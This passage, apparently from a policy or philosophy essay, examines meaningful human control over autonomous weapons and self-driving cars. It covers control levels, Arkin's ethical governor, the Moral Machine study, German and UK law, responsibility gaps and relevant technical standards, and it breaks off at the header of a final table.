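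Self-driving vehicles also have some limits set well in advance and others set shortly before use. Engineers define the operational design domain long before a trip, but a robotaxi company can close a flooded district to its cars on the morning of the trip. The passenger usually sets none of these limits, whereas a commander sets a weapon's limits and also orders the attack.

### Control that varies with the weapon

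The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, accept this to some extent for targets that planners know about and can map in advance. They reject it for weapons that look for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may not last. But they reject a ban on all autonomy in targeting, which would rule out rocket defences that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

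One proposal uses if-then rules to set the level of human control over a weapon. The "if" part describes what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, including whether it loiters, learns or flies in a swarm. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control. *Filling the Empty Box*, an earlier article by the same authors, numbers these levels.

| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
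|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance; people or crewed objects in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks; a person can veto | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
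| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Generally never |

A state that wants less human control than the default would have to make the case for it, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this strictness is justified because no one can know much in advance about how a weapon will behave in a confused battle.

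They call level 5 with limits on time and area "boxed autonomy". They argue that these limits are enough only if the box is so small that each decision to attack can be reliably traced to a person. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks meets this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Their borderline case is the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must be confident that there are targets in the box. They still consider this mode unsuitable for an exception, because the missile selects what to hit. The Royal Air Force found the early version, which had only this mode, incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had laser guidance added so that a person could select the target.

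These proposals differ widely on the patrol boat at sea. The boat has a crew, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably require a person to approve the attack, even with no civilians nearby. The ICRC treats a warship as an object and would allow the attack within strict limits if someone could supervise and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits give the user enough certainty.

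Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that control should vary with the weapon and its use, but their boundary between levels 2 and 3 is weak. If software proposes one target for approval, the system is at level 3. Adding a second, obviously worse target raises it to level 2 without improving the operator's judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training and explanations that operators can understand, which would probably improve decisions more than a longer list of targets would.

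Their default would also be hard to negotiate. States would have to agree on an exception for existing defensive guns, and a rival could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A treaty that listed the uncontroversial exceptions from the start would avoid much of this problem.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Operating limits can keep a weapon away from most schools, but a weapon may still come across a protected building that nobody marked. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed software to deal with such cases. His "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and works in five steps:

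1. The robot's ordinary software proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor turns sensor data and intelligence into statements it can reason about, such as "the target is a hostile vehicle" or "the target is in a cemetery".
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders oblige the robot to attack this target. If no order does, it blocks the attack even though nothing prohibits it.
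5. It estimates the harm to civilians from different weapons, aiming points and release positions, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire.

Arkin tested a prototype in simulation. One scenario was based on American forces' decision in Afghanistan in 2006 not to fire on a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. Arkin's design also let an operator override a refusal, but the operator had to accept responsibility for doing so.

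Arkin compared his robot with real soldiers, not ideal ones. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. This is a serious argument, since the people who control weapons sometimes commit war crimes. But Arkin did not assume he would succeed, and he acknowledged "daunting problems", above all in recognising targets.

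Most of these problems arise at the second step. The rule against attacking cemeteries is useless if the software doesn't recognise the cemetery. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to image recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool them. Image recognition has since improved a great deal, but an enemy will still look for its weaknesses. The problem at the fifth step is that someone has to decide how much harm to civilians is acceptable for a given military advantage. The governor applies a human judgement if a commander enters a figure for each mission, but if a programmer fixed the figure years earlier, it may not fit the battle.

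Amoroso and Tamburrini add that even a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall could make some that any soldier would avoid. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but not to reject the governor. Its logic doesn't require the attack to come from a robot, so an army could use the same software to check strikes that officers propose, and block or flag one aimed at a cemetery. The software could then restrain an angry soldier, and a person could still notice when it mistook a turtle for a rifle.

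### Crash choices and the Moral Machine

For road vehicles, the debate about ethical codes has centred on unavoidable crashes. The largest study of public opinion on such crashes is *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, for example killing an elderly pedestrian by staying on course or a child by swerving. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The website collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

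The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, so people choosing between the two spared the young about three times out of four. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, which makes it harder to use public opinion to justify a single worldwide code.

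The enormous sample makes random error tiny, but the participants were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so they did not represent their countries. They also could not say that age or status should not count. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people this option in a reply published in 2020, and most wanted driverless cars to treat people equally. The original answers may therefore show whom people would spare if they had to discriminate, not whether they want cars to discriminate. Even if most people did prefer killing the old, that would not show that doing so is right.

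The dilemmas also left out uncertainty, which is the main difficulty in a real emergency. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it brakes in its lane, and 10% of such impacts are fatal. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist at a speed that is fatal half the time. Braking then carries a 6% risk of a death and swerving 5%, so swerving looks slightly better. But if the chance of hitting the cyclist is actually 15%, the risk from swerving is 7.5%. A car with half a second to act can hardly estimate such chances to within five percentage points, and it has even less information about anyone's age or social status.

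The more common moral choices involve small risks, and software makes them on every trip, whether or not anyone calls them ethical. For example, moving 30 cm away from a cyclist brings a car that much closer to oncoming traffic.

### Germany's rules

Germany's transport ministry set up an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. In June 2017 it published 20 rules for automated driving. Several concern crashes:

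- Avoiding danger in the first place comes before any rule for dilemmas.
- Human life takes priority over animals and property.
- When a crash is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- People who are not involved in creating the risk must not be sacrificed for those who are.
- No one may offset victims against one another, but programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.

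The commission also concluded that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised in advance. The second rule matches Moral Machine respondents' preference for humans over animals, but the third conflicts with their preference for the young. The last rule is an uneasy compromise, because a developer who programs a car to endanger one person instead of five might call this a general reduction in injuries, while that person's family might call it offsetting victims.

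Germany has turned part of this into binding law. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids ranking the safety of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants.

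The ban on using personal characteristics is easier to follow than most ethical rules, because developers can comply largely by not programming the car to detect them. A car that never estimates anyone's age can't deliberately use it. But the philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car minimises expected injury, it hits the rider with the helmet, which puts the more careful rider at a disadvantage. A helmet is probably not a personal characteristic under German law, so the law may not settle this case.

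### The careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom relies on a general standard instead of a list of choices. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for their use to make roads safer. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain.

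British law already judges human drivers in much the same way. A driver is guilty of careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts decide this afterwards and can allow for a sudden emergency. A developer has to make the choice in advance, with months to think about what a driver would have to decide in half a second.

The standard gives a usable answer for most emergencies. A careful driver slows down before the danger arises, then brakes hard and stays in the lane unless there is clearly room to swerve. The standard gives almost no guidance on choosing between two victims, because careful drivers have no established way of making that choice. It also doesn't specify whether a vehicle has to match careful drivers in every situation or only overall. A car with an excellent overall record might still pass a stopped school bus,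 a mistake few careful drivers would make. The safety principles should therefore address particular situations as well as averages.

### Did anyone decide this case?

Firlej and Taeihagh's case for counting an ethical code as human control is convincing only if somebody made the moral choice. Suppose engineers decide that their car should never mount the pavement to protect its occupants. If the car later stays on the road and hits a wall, it has done what they decided. They did not know about that wall, but they had thought about that kind of crash and accepted the result.

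Suppose engineers program a car to minimise the expected force of a collision, and it steers away from a parked van and into a person in a wheelchair, whom it has classified as a light object. The engineers chose the rule but not this outcome, which they would probably have rejected if someone had described it to them. Their code determined what the car did, but it did not carry out their moral choice.

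Many systems have no explicit ethical rule. Software that learns to drive from recordings of human driving may tend to swerve left in an emergency because drivers in the recordings did so. This tendency can determine who gets hurt as firmly as a written rule would, but nobody chose it. A code should count as human control only if it reflects a choice its developers can state and they have checked the outcomes in the kinds of cases where it is likely to matter. For a learned system, they could run thousands of simulated emergencies and look for patterns in who gets hit. Until they do this, describing the system's behaviour as a moral choice is misleading.

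### Why regulators mostly left the category empty

The 2018 federal guidance recommended testing how a vehicle's software handles imminent crashes but did not specify what the software should do. Firlej and Taeihagh attribute regulators' general reluctance to impose requirements to worries about stifling innovation and to disagreement over how to validate AI.

This is only part of the explanation, because the federal government had briefly addressed the subject. In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, it listed ethical considerations among 15 areas that companies should assess, and asked them to make ethical choices consciously and openly. The 2017 version cut the list to 12 areas and left ethics out.

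Public opinion gives officials a reason to stay silent about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), found that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to own a car that protected them. Respondents rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at a median of 59 out of 100 without a legal requirement to sacrifice passengers, and 21 with one. If driverless cars are safer overall, such a requirement could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off.

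Companies have also learned to avoid the subject. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager told *Car and Driver* that the company's future cars would put their occupants first, and the company soon disowned the remark.

Regulators have good reasons not to address every dilemma. Pure choices between two victims are rare, and investigators can seldom establish afterwards what the alternatives were. Better brakes and earlier detection will probably save far more people than a perfect rule for choosing between victims. But these reasons don't apply to simple prohibitions like Germany's, which impose little burden and require no general theory of ethics. American regulators could ban weighing people by personal characteristics without deciding whether a car should consider how many people it would harm.

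The category is empty for weapons as well, and Firlej and Taeihagh leave it out of their table of military controls. The gap is easier to defend for weapons because the law of war already contains the moral rules and addresses them to people. The ICRC argues that commanders remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this judgement to a machine. An official ethical code for weapons could imply that they can delegate it. An army that wants Arkin's safeguards could avoid that implication by letting the software block attacks but not authorise them.

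## Whether control by design is human control, and who answers for it

People can determine what a machine does through testing, operating limits and ethical codes, but they are usually not present when it acts. Firlej and Taeihagh call this influence indirect control, though a critic could reply that it isn't control at all.

### The case against design as control

The critic's argument runs as follows:

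1. A person controls an action only if they can affect that particular action.
2. Designers cannot affect a machine's particular actions, because they finished their work earlier and could not foresee them.
3. Design therefore makes a machine reliable, but it doesn't give anyone control over what the machine does.

Suppose a driverless car brakes for a dog. The engineer who wrote the braking software two years earlier knows nothing about the dog and may be asleep. It seems odd to say the engineer is controlling the car.

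The first premise is too strict if it requires a person to be able to affect the action while it is happening. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, points out that long-range artillery would fail this test. Horowitz and Scharre made a similar point about thrown stones. If the gunner's earlier choice of where to aim counts as control, the premise no longer separates the gunner from the designer, and the argument then depends on what designers can foresee.

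The law also recognises control that nobody is exercising. Smith notes that American securities regulators define control as having power, whether or not it is used. A manufacturer that can disable a car's software overnight has this kind of power over the next day's trips, but not over a car that is already braking. Researchers at the University of York similarly describe human control as a decision made beforehand to let a system operate or to stop it from operating.

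An officer who approves each strike by reflex passes the critic's test but still lacks control. The first premise gives only a necessary condition for control, so this case doesn't refute it. But the critic needs another condition, such as understanding, and a careful designer may meet that condition better than the officer does.

The second premise is true of individual actions but not of kinds of action, since the engineer did foresee animals on the road. Foreseeing the kind is enough when nearly all its instances call for the same response, as with school buses that have their stop signs out. But whether a lorry is a lawful target may depend on who is inside. The premise is therefore much stronger against a weapon that targets lorries than against a car that stops for school buses.

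Even if both premises were true, design could provide more than reliability. For example, an image classifier correctly sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it stopped being reliable when someone showed it a husky in the snow. Designers who find and correct such a flaw learn what the machine responds to, which they could not have learned from a good test score alone.

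The critic is still right about individual actions. Design can give people control over a kind of action, but it can't by itself satisfy a rule that requires human control over each attack.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what else control requires, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help an injured neighbour lacks this control because fear overrides a reason they fully accept. A victim of brainwashing lacks it because the process is not their own.

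Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to systems made up of people and machines. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would hold fire when children are near the target, the system must detect the children and hold fire.
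- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The people whose reasons count need not be operators. A car that will not exceed the speed limit may frustrate its driver, but it responds to the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

Tracing takes its name from the way philosophers explain a drunk driver's guilt. The driver may be unable to choose well at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, objects to treating accountability as part of control, because it becomes relevant only after an attack and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. This is true of a trial, but a commander who expects to answer for a weapon has a reason to learn its limits and refuse a bad launch.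 Responsibility therefore has to be traceable to someone before the weapon is used.

### A car that switches between modes

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the account to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. It orders reasons by how closely each bears on the car's behaviour. The intention to steer right is very close, the plan to get home safely is further away, and traffic laws and social norms are further still. An ordinary car only has to respond to the closest reasons, because the driver handles the rest. A car that steers itself takes over part of the driver's job, so it also has to respond to some of the more distant reasons.

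In the 2016 Williston crash, the Tesla would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car failed to act on that intention because it didn't detect the lorry or recognize that he was in no position to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better system could have slowed down and eventually stopped in the emergency lane when he didn't respond to its warnings.

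Tracing may also have failed, since it requires one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. A manufacturer can know its system's limits but shift responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions, while a driver can accept that responsibility but overestimate the car or their own ability to take over in time.

One could fix this by teaching drivers more about the car or by holding the manufacturer responsible for predictable inattention. The second option looks more promising because the manufacturer can study failures across its whole fleet, while most drivers learn only from trips on which nothing went wrong.

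People can also improve tracking without changing the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. A separate lane is practical for an airport shuttle but hardly for a taxi in an old city centre.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test whether AI models that make driving decisions meet the tracking condition. The test checks whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, and it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. A good result would be evidence of tracking in the situations tested, but not evidence that anyone understands the car well enough to answer for it.

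*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) focuses on the driver, combining measurements of behaviour with questionnaires about how much control drivers feel they have. Their answers are most informative when they don't match the measurements, as with a complacent driver.

### An autonomous weapon

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robotic weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks without supervision on a typical battlefield. To meet this condition, such a weapon would even have to recognise civilians who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance.

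They also doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could take control of it. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this even if the general isn't able to.

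Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Suppose its programmers know this but consider it the commander's job to decide where to use the weapon. The commander accepts that job but believes the weapon can recognise a tractor. Both act in good faith, and the weapon destroys a farmer's tractor. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the weapon was outside meaningful human control even though its programmers knew its limits well.

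The account also implies, surprisingly, that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because a weapon can be under control without being used well. That is reasonable, but it makes "relevant reasons" ambiguous, because the phrase refers to the law of war when they criticise autonomous weapons and to the commander's own aims in this example.

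Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must track normative reasons, considerations that actually count for or against an action. The unlawful attack would probably fail this test. He adds that this requirement conflicts with many versions of consequentialism, which hold that the same reasons apply to everyone. If everyone has the same reason to spare a child, we can hardly tell from a weapon's response to that reason whose weapon it is or who should answer for it.

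Wood rejects the tracking condition, at least as a demand on the weapon. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F (22°C), which is too cold for a colleague with a medical condition who is due to visit that day. The thermostat cannot detect this, but Wood says it is still under his control and he has simply been forgetful. He argues that a weapon likewise doesn't need to weigh moral reasons if people set suitable limits on its targets, area and time. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control over the policy loop is what matters.

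This objection is weaker than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the users and surroundings as part of the system. A commander who keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farmland makes that system respond to the danger to farmers, even though the weapon can't recognise a tractor. The real disagreement is about what happens when the facts change after launch. Wood holds that the weapon remains under control because it still follows the commander's rules. But if a farmer drives into the area, the commander's reason for thinking those rules safe no longer holds, and nothing in the system responds to that. The narrow limits Wood insists on would make such cases rarer.

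Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control over the gun, but not over where each bullet lands. People who demand human control over individual attacks are concerned with what each attack hits.

### How the account fits the typology

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Firlej and Taeihagh that people can exercise control without being present. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explicitly connects the two accounts, describing tracking as a form of indirect control that can lead back to designers, legislators or other decision-makers.

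But the two approaches divide cases differently. The typology depends on who operates the machine and who can intervene, while tracking and tracing depend on whether the machine responds to the reasons of the people involved and whether those people understand it.

| | Probably meets both conditions | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct control** | An officer studies each proposed strike and knows where the software tends to go wrong | An officer approves every proposed strike by reflex |
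| **Indirect control only** | A driverless shuttle runs in a closed lane, and its operator knows its limits | A commander sends out the anti-tank weapon without knowing that it can't recognise tractors |

The typology is easier to apply than the tracking condition. An inspector can quickly find out whether a car has an override. To judge whether the car meets the tracking condition, the inspector would need to know which reasons are relevant and how reliably the car must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people will disagree about this. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat both conditions as matters of degree, which is more realistic but leaves the inspector without a threshold for passing a car.

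### Command instead of control

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people could command autonomous weapons even when they can't control them directly. Some systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as underwater drones on long patrols, do so little for so long that their operators stop paying attention. Devitt would therefore have people decide at a time when they can think properly.

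Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would first work through possible scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" setting out the authorised missions, legal duties, acceptable risks and who is responsible for which functions. The system would keep records for review after the operation.

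This would produce a document signed by a commander who had studied the system and accepted responsibility for it, which is much of what tracing requires. But the signature would mean little if the commander had received only partial information. Devitt compares this with informed consent in medicine and argues that such a commander would not have acted autonomously enough to be morally responsible.

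The main objection is that nobody can plan for enough of what might happen. Devitt herself cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. Planning is probably harder in war, since the enemy has a reason to create situations the directive doesn't cover.

Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind or deviate from the agreement. The restriction is a good answer for robots that search a collapsed mine, or a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship. The machine's adherence to the plan is more of a weakness, because someone should deviate from a plan that no longer fits the situation. Doctors and relatives can interpret a medical directive that doesn't quite fit, but nobody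 can do this for a weapon that is out of contact.

The comparison with medicine is also limited because patients sign advance directives about their own bodies. An advance directive can make a commander's decision more disciplined and leave a record of it, but it concerns what will happen to people in the target area, who have not consented to it.

### When nobody could foresee the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that it may be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. It may also be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders didn't determine what the weapon attacked, and punishing the machine makes no sense, which would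 leave nobody to answer for the deaths.

This argument doesn't adequately account for people who knowingly took a risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't control how the coin lands, but they chose to rely on it and can't blame it for the result. A commander who has read the programmers' warning and launches the weapon anyway is in a similar position. People can therefore be responsible for an outcome they didn't control, so closing the responsibility gap would not prove that anyone had control.

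Sparrow's argument is stronger if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred, despite honest and thorough testing. Blaming someone would then be unfair, but the same is true when a bridge collapses because of a defect no engineer of the time could have known about. Such cases are a good reason to compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. It is probably more common that programmers know the system's limits while commanders carry the responsibility, and better training and clearer duties can close that gap.

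### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, in which someone with little control gets the blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light went out because the valve had received the signal to close. The operators therefore thought it had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although designers had chosen what the light would indicate.

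Something similar happened after the Tempe crash, when prosecutors declined to charge Uber but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator bore some of the blame, so the objection is mainly that the company's decisions led to no criminal charge, and less that she was punished. Devitt applies Elish's idea to soldiers whose diminished role in a complex system makes them lose their grasp of a situation and their ability to act on it.

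A legislature worried about a responsibility gap may require that some human always be responsible, and the operator is the easiest person to name. But if the operator can't understand or stop the machine, the rule closes the gap by creating a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that responsibility assigned this way may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A better rule would give each duty to someone who has the information and power to carry it out.

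### Who answers in law

The law already divides these duties, but it does so very differently for weapons and vehicles.

| Cause of harm | Who may face punishment | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A commander or operator with the required state of mind | The state, if it broke international law |
| Level 2 car | Usually the driver | The driver, the manufacturer or both |
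| British self-driving car with a person ready to take over | Mainly the company, for safety offences; the person, for remaining duties | The insurer first, which can then recover from whoever was at fault |
| British self-driving car with nobody in that role | The company or the licensed operator, for safety offences | The insurer first, as above |

A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not necessarily a violation, so a weapon's unforeseeable error might leave the state with no legal duty to pay. Victims also have few ways to claim compensation directly. American law, for example, bars claims against the government that arise from combatant activities in wartime.

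Criminal law requires more. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused acted with intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness for certain war crimes. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by forces under their command, but Smith notes that this depends on a narrow idea of "effective control". The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it covers crimes by subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would usually have to show what the commander personally knew when ordering the launch, and a signed directive like Devitt's could provide some of that evidence.

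Courts can divide responsibility for a car crash more easily. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when his car ran through a junction. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion. Tesla blamed the driver alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

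The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the company contested the verdict. Other juries don't have to follow this one, but it shows that a court can hold a driver responsible without assigning him all the blame. The tracing condition requires one person who both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, but the jury didn't have to find such a person.

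The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns many duties before any crash. To get a self-driving car authorised, a company must take responsibility for keeping it able to drive safely and legally without human monitoring. This company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", will often be the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold information the law requires, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

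If the car may need someone to take over, that person is called the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as running a red light, but they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove which piece of software failed.

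This arrangement largely avoids a moral crumple zone while the car is driving, but the handover remains a risk. The user-in-charge generally loses the immunity when the period for taking over ends, even if they haven't taken over. The Act therefore requires the car to give enough time and to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If regulators accept a period long enough only for alert drivers, they will put some of the blame for a design decision on the user-in-charge.

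The immunity doesn't protect Level 2 drivers. For them, the Act's most useful provision may be its marketing restriction, which makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. A driver who knows what the car can't do is more likely to prevent a crash, and it is fairer to blame them if they don't.

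## What the typology tells rule-makers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act assigns most duties to a particular company or person, but somebody still has to work out what each duty involves, such as how many seconds are enough for a handover. Firlej and Taeihagh hoped their typology would help with these details and expected technical standards to supply many of them.

### The study's advice on standards

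Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish rules, which bind people, from standards, which are guidelines that a recognised body approves by consensus. Standards suit a fast-changing technology because a committee can revise them without waiting for a legislature. They can also gain legal force, for example if a regulator accepts them as proof of compliance or an army writes them into a contract.

Their advice follows the two halves of the typology and adds a third task:

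- **Indirect control** needs standards for measuring, testing and certifying what a system can do, especially when something fails. It also needs a programme of ethics certification.
- **Direct control** needs standards for operators' qualifications, manual overrides and communication links.
- **The connection between them** needs interoperability standards. Some of these are technical and make radios, software and databases work together. Others make people, procedures and machines work together.

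The second Patriot shooting of 2003 shows why the non-technical kind matters, because the officer's order got through but had an effect he did not intend.

The study's recommendation on ethics is its weakest. Firlej and Taeihagh want certification to cover transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and IEEE, an international engineering association, now runs a programme called CertifAIEd that does roughly this. Bias testing is useful if a car detects some pedestrians less reliably than others. But a car could pass all these checks even if its developers had never decided whether it may mount the pavement to protect its passengers. The study's ethical-code category covers such choices, so it needs a standard for recording them and testing their results.

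### Standards for direct control

In 2020 Firlej and Taeihagh found that the main standards bodies working on AI had paid less attention to direct control than to software. They also worried that committees were writing AI standards before agreeing on basic terms.

In 2022, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. A robotaxi that must stay in its mapped city would not qualify. Neither would a loitering weapon with a fixed target profile, though the Pentagon calls such a weapon autonomous. A committee that applied this vocabulary to weapons would exclude most of the ones governments are arguing about, which supports the study's advice to ask about the human role instead.

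Several standards cover parts of direct control, but engineers wrote most of them for other machines.

| Standard | What it covers | What sector rules still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Observing an AI system, taking control of it and handing control back | How much time a particular operator needs |
| ISO 13850 (2015) | Emergency stops on machinery | What to do when stopping is dangerous |
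| IEC 62682 | Alarms in process plants such as refineries | How many vehicles or weapons one person can supervise |
| NATO STANAG 4586 | Connections between drones and control stations | Whether the operator has time to judge an attack |

ISO/IEC TS 8200 comes closest to what Firlej and Taeihagh wanted, because it treats a transfer of control as a process that takes time and can fail. But it covers many kinds of AI, so it is too general to specify how long a sleepy driver needs to take control.

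ISO 13850 is much more exact. It requires an emergency stop to work at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop must either cut power immediately or brake the machine under power and then cut it. This is a good rule for a factory press, which is safe once it stops, but a bad one for an aircraft, and a lorry that lost power in the fast lane could cause a crash.

A rule can set a numerical limit on workload, as the refinery standard does. It treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator, and about two every ten minutes as the most one person can manage. If 12 remote assistants share 1,000 requests an hour, each handles about 83 an hour, or 14 every ten minutes. The refinery figures don't transfer directly, since diagnosing a pressure fault usually takes longer than confirming that a junction is clear. But a transport regulator could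 set the same kind of limit after measuring how assistants' accuracy falls as requests increase.

NATO's standard grades a control station's capabilities, from receiving a drone's data second-hand to flying the drone through launch and landing. This lets allied forces know what a particular station can do. An operator with all of these capabilities could still lack the time or information to use them well.

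Each sector already has a standard that partly links direct and indirect control by requiring more design control when people lose direct control. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts software by its authority over a hazard and by whether there is time for an independent intervention. For the same severity of harm, software that leaves no such time needs the most rigorous checks. ISO 26262 does something similar for cars by rating how easily a driver could avoid the harm.

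This approach works only if engineers are realistic about the human operator. If Uber's engineers had assumed that the operator would be alert and could always brake in time, they could have justified less rigorous checks on the software. There still doesn't appear to be a widely used cross-sector standard for testing that assumption.

### What each type of control needs

The table below lists the requirements in Firlej and Taeihagh's typology and adds who must show that each rule works and what evidence would show that it doesn't. Operating limits have their own row because someone other than the designer often sets them.

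| Type | What the rule must specify | Who must show compliance | What would reveal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
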